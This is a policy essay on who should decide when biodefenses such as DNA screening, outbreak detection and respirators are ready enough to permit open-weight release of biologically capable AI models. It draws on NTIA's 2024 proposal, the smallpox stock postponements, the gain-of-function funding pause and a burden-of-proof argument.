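A model can also change after it is published. In March 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* warned that a model's present abilities are a poor guide to its later ones. It gave the example of Evo, whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for safety. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses. These viruses infect people but are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them. The example therefore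 shows how quickly users can add what a developer left out, but it does not show actual harm.

A condition written for known viruses could therefore permit the release of a model that users later improve until it helps with new ones. An assessor could allow for this by having a skilled team train the model further before testing it, and by requiring defenses against the threats the improved model could help create. But the assessor would still be guessing about training methods not yet invented.

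### The NTIA proposal

The American government has considered the opposite approach, letting developers publish until officials find signs of danger. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to study open weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones.

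NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. They would use closed models as an early warning of what open models will soon be able to do, and measure the open-weight lag, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway".

An NTIA appendix shows how officials might decide about AI and weapons. They would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The table gives part of NTIA's sample answer.

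| Who the model enables | Materials from a specialty supplier with no legal restrictions | Materials from a heavily regulated supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a doctorate | Restrict materials | Do nothing |
| Someone with a master's degree | Restrict models or materials | Do nothing |
| Someone with a bachelor's degree, or a hobbyist | Restrict models or materials, or control the further training of closed models | Restrict models |
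| An average person | Restrict models or materials, or control the further training of closed models | Restrict models |

In the second row, regulating the suppliers removes the reason to restrict the model, so NTIA's template works like a readiness condition with one defense. That reason remains in the third row even if suppliers are regulated. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with an undergraduate science degree, so under this template even strict DNA screening would not clear a CB-1 model for open release. NTIA warns that the template illustrates a process and does not recommend thresholds. The template also omits outbreak detection and respirators, which might change whether a model should be restricted.

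NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. CAISI has since measured how far some open models trail closed ones, though not in virology. No agency appears to have turned the sample table into a working rule.

### Candidates for the job

Five kinds of judge come up in the debate. The table compares them as they are now, under current law.

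| Judge | Expertise | Access to classified information | Independence | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model, knows little about defenses | Usually little | Gains or loses money from the decision | Can withhold its own weights |
| A national AI institute | Model testing, some biology | Possible through security agencies | Depends on the government of the day | Mostly advisory |
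| Health and biodefense agencies | Outbreaks, vaccines and stockpiles | Yes | Would be judging their own work | Over public health and research money, not weights |
| Auditors licensed under the 2026 California and Illinois laws | Checking records and repeating tests | Usually none | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Comes from state law and stops short of national defenses |
| An international panel | Can recruit from anywhere | Only what governments share | Separate from any company, less so from governments | None without a treaty |

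Developers are the first to see a new ability in an AI model, but it takes weapons experts to judge when that ability creates a real danger, according to Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, proposes a standing forum where AI companies and outside security experts would decide together which abilities need limits. The proposal came from a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California.

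A company's own assessment is weak evidence when outsiders can't check it. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They suggest pairing national AI institutes with security agencies, so that testers can use classified information about threats and publish general guidance without revealing it.

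In the United States, NIST is already responsible for some of the testing needed to judge readiness. Its CAISI tests models, and NIST will also test DNA screening tools and suppliers under the November 2026 policy. Neither role gives NIST authority over hospitals or the national stockpile.

Health agencies know most about respirators and outbreaks, but they also run many of the programs an assessor would have to inspect. An agency would have reason to overstate its stockpile's readiness to avoid admitting a failure, or to understate it if it wanted a larger budget. Outside testers should therefore run the drills, with the agency supplying access and data. Licensed auditors might do some of this work, but the power to inspect a developer's records wouldn't let them order a hospital in another state to hold a drill.

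Özcan and colleagues point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for an international panel. The board regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the treaty banning those weapons, but it only advises governments. That treaty has inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. A panel on open weights would probably also begin as an advisory body, with even less power of enforcement behind it.

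The choice of experts can also affect the verdict. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the American National Academies and one by RAND. Both concluded that current systems still needed a user with considerable expertise. But the National Academies focused on biological design tools and sounded fairly reassuring, while RAND focused on language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance. A panel's view of how urgent the danger is could therefore depend on which of these fields its members come from.

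### Greenblatt's standard

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Ryan Greenblatt asks for a decision-maker who is impartial, legitimate and free of conflicts of interest, and gives a well-informed, representative citizens' assembly as an example. Few candidates would qualify. The open developer wants to release its model, and closed developers gain customers if it can't. Companies that sell screened DNA gain from stricter screening rules. The Munich exercise included the chief executive of a DNA synthesis company, one of its scientists and the founder of Concordia AI, who know the subject well but would have a stake in the result.

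A citizens' assembly has no such stake, but its members could not run a mock order or read classified reports. It would be better suited to making the value judgment in the specimen condition, which is how many expected deaths to accept in exchange for the benefits of openness. Technical bodies could then test whether the defenses met that standard. This division would keep experts from presenting a choice about acceptable deaths as a measurement, though the assembly would still need them to explain its options.

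Someone also needs the power to enforce the judgment about readiness. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that the Commerce Department could use its control over exports to restrict software and data that pose biosecurity risks. It recommended considering narrow export controls for the most dangerous models. But American export rules have generally exempted freely available software, so the department would probably have to change those rules first. NTIA adds that any restriction would need constitutional review, including on free speech grounds.

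### Smallpox and the moving deadline

The World Health Assembly, where the member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) make decisions, has spent decades deciding when to destroy the last official stocks of smallpox virus, which would be irreversible. It declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and within a few years only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially held the virus. WHO's experts recommended destroying these stocks, but planned dates in 1993 and 1995 passed without action. In 1996 the Assembly set a date of June 30, 1999.

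A month before that date, the Assembly postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, so that scientists could use the live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. In 2002 it extended the research without a deadline and said it would set a new destruction date when the results allowed countries to reach a consensus. It discussed the matter again in 2007, 2011 and 2014 but never set a date, and both collections still exist.

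The defenses improved. By 2013 most of WHO's advisers on smallpox research thought scientists no longer needed the live virus for vaccines or diagnostic tests, though a majority thought it was still needed to develop drugs. American regulators approved one smallpox drug in 2018, a safer vaccine in 2019 and a second drug in 2021. These advances did not end the postponement, because the Assembly had never said which products would be enough.

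It also became less clear what destroying the two smallpox collections would achieve. In 2017 Canadian scientists revealed that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had bought. If somebody could rebuild smallpox too, destroying the collections would not remove the threat, and some people saw this as a reason to keep working on defenses.

A readiness condition judged by "consensus" could last just as long. The two countries that held the smallpox virus also ran the research and favored keeping the stocks, so they had influence over when the work counted as finished. Closed AI companies would have a similar interest in a long wait if they sat on the panel that judged biodefense. The comparison has limits, because keeping the smallpox stocks burdened the public very little, whereas withholding a general model deprives many people of something useful. WHO also had only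 two laboratories to deal with, while any number of developers might eventually be able to publish a biologically capable model.

### The gain-of-function pause

The American pause on gain-of-function research had a definite end, but ending it did not require the danger to fall. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped about 20 projects and later exempted roughly half.

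The pause was to last until the government had a new policy for deciding which experiments to fund. A federal advisory board on biosecurity led the review, and a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, analyzed the risks and benefits. In May 2016 the board recommended extra scrutiny for a small group of experiments. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals before funding them.

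Officials could meet this test because it required only a written procedure, not safer laboratories or evidence that an escaped virus would be easier to contain. The stated goal stayed the same for all 38 months, but it was modest. In the first years afterward, the department reviewed only a few projects and did not name the reviewers, which led critics to doubt that the procedure was working. In May 2025, the presidential order that withdrew the old DNA screening framework also suspended dangerous federally funded gain-of-function research until officials had written another policy.

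The pause applied only to federal money, so privately funded laboratories could continue. A developer that voluntarily waits for biodefense has the same problem, because its competitors can still release their models. The more useful lesson from how the pause ended is that if a government promises to end a hold on open weights once it has "a framework for assessing readiness", it can keep the promise by writing the framework, without buying any respirators.

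### Who has to prove what

NTIA would let developers release models openly unless the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits, and it wants significant evidence before any restriction. Özcan and colleagues take the opposite default and would open an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Anthropic argues for mandatory testing to find out whether open models carry more risk, rather than assuming an answer. Someone would still have to decide what to do when results are inconclusive, as they were in Active Site's laboratory trial.

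The better default depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the defenses are not good enough. Let *L* be the harm from publishing anyway, and *B* the benefit lost by waiting when the defenses were in fact good enough. Publishing has an expected cost of *p* × *L* and waiting has one of (1 − *p*) × *B*, so waiting is better when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the harm would be ten times the lost benefit, a developer should wait whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the harm would equal the lost benefit, it should wait only when the probability exceeds 50%. So people who disagree about defaults may agree about how good the defenses are, but disagree about how much an open model is worth or how bad the epidemic would be.

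Closed developers already act on a cautious default when they apply safeguards against a danger they can't rule out. They lose fairly little revenue by doing so, because they can keep selling the model. An open developer that can't rule out the same danger has to give up the release.

The default also affects who pays for evidence. If developers may publish unless somebody shows that a model is dangerous, they have little reason to fund difficult tests that might stop them. Most open-weight model families have been released without thorough tests. Requiring developers to wait would give them a strong reason to get the tests done. But a readiness condition also requires proof that hospitals, DNA suppliers and laboratories that monitor sewage are prepared, and developers don't control any of these. A government could block every open release indefinitely by neglecting its own defenses.

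### Whether the condition should expire

An expiry date would limit this power. Suppose a hold imposed at the end of 2026 lapsed after two years unless the judge renewed it and published reasons. On the earlier timetables, screening for federally funded American buyers should be working by the end of 2028, and screening by all American suppliers might be. Outbreak detection, respirators and worldwide screening would not be ready. The judge would have to renew the hold or allow the model's release without them, but would at least have to explain publicly what had been built and what was late.

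If the condition had a hard expiry date with no renewal, governments and developers could both do nothing until that date, and the condition would become a delay of fixed length. Unlimited renewal risks repeating the smallpox postponements. One compromise is to allow renewal only if the government has met its building targets for the year, so that it can't keep a model closed while cutting the defenses that would allow its release. But if the government missed its targets, the developer could release a dangerous model while the public was still unprotected.

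A hold could also lapse when someone else publishes an equivalent model. With a seven-month lag, this clause would usually take effect long before the two years ended. The judge would need evidence that the other model was equally capable in biology, not just on general benchmarks.

Test results should also expire. If each result is valid for 12 months, a developer that wants to publish in month 13 has to wait for new tests. But if screening fails its next test a month after a developer releases a model's weights, the judge can only stop the next model, and the only remedy for the published one is to repair the screening.
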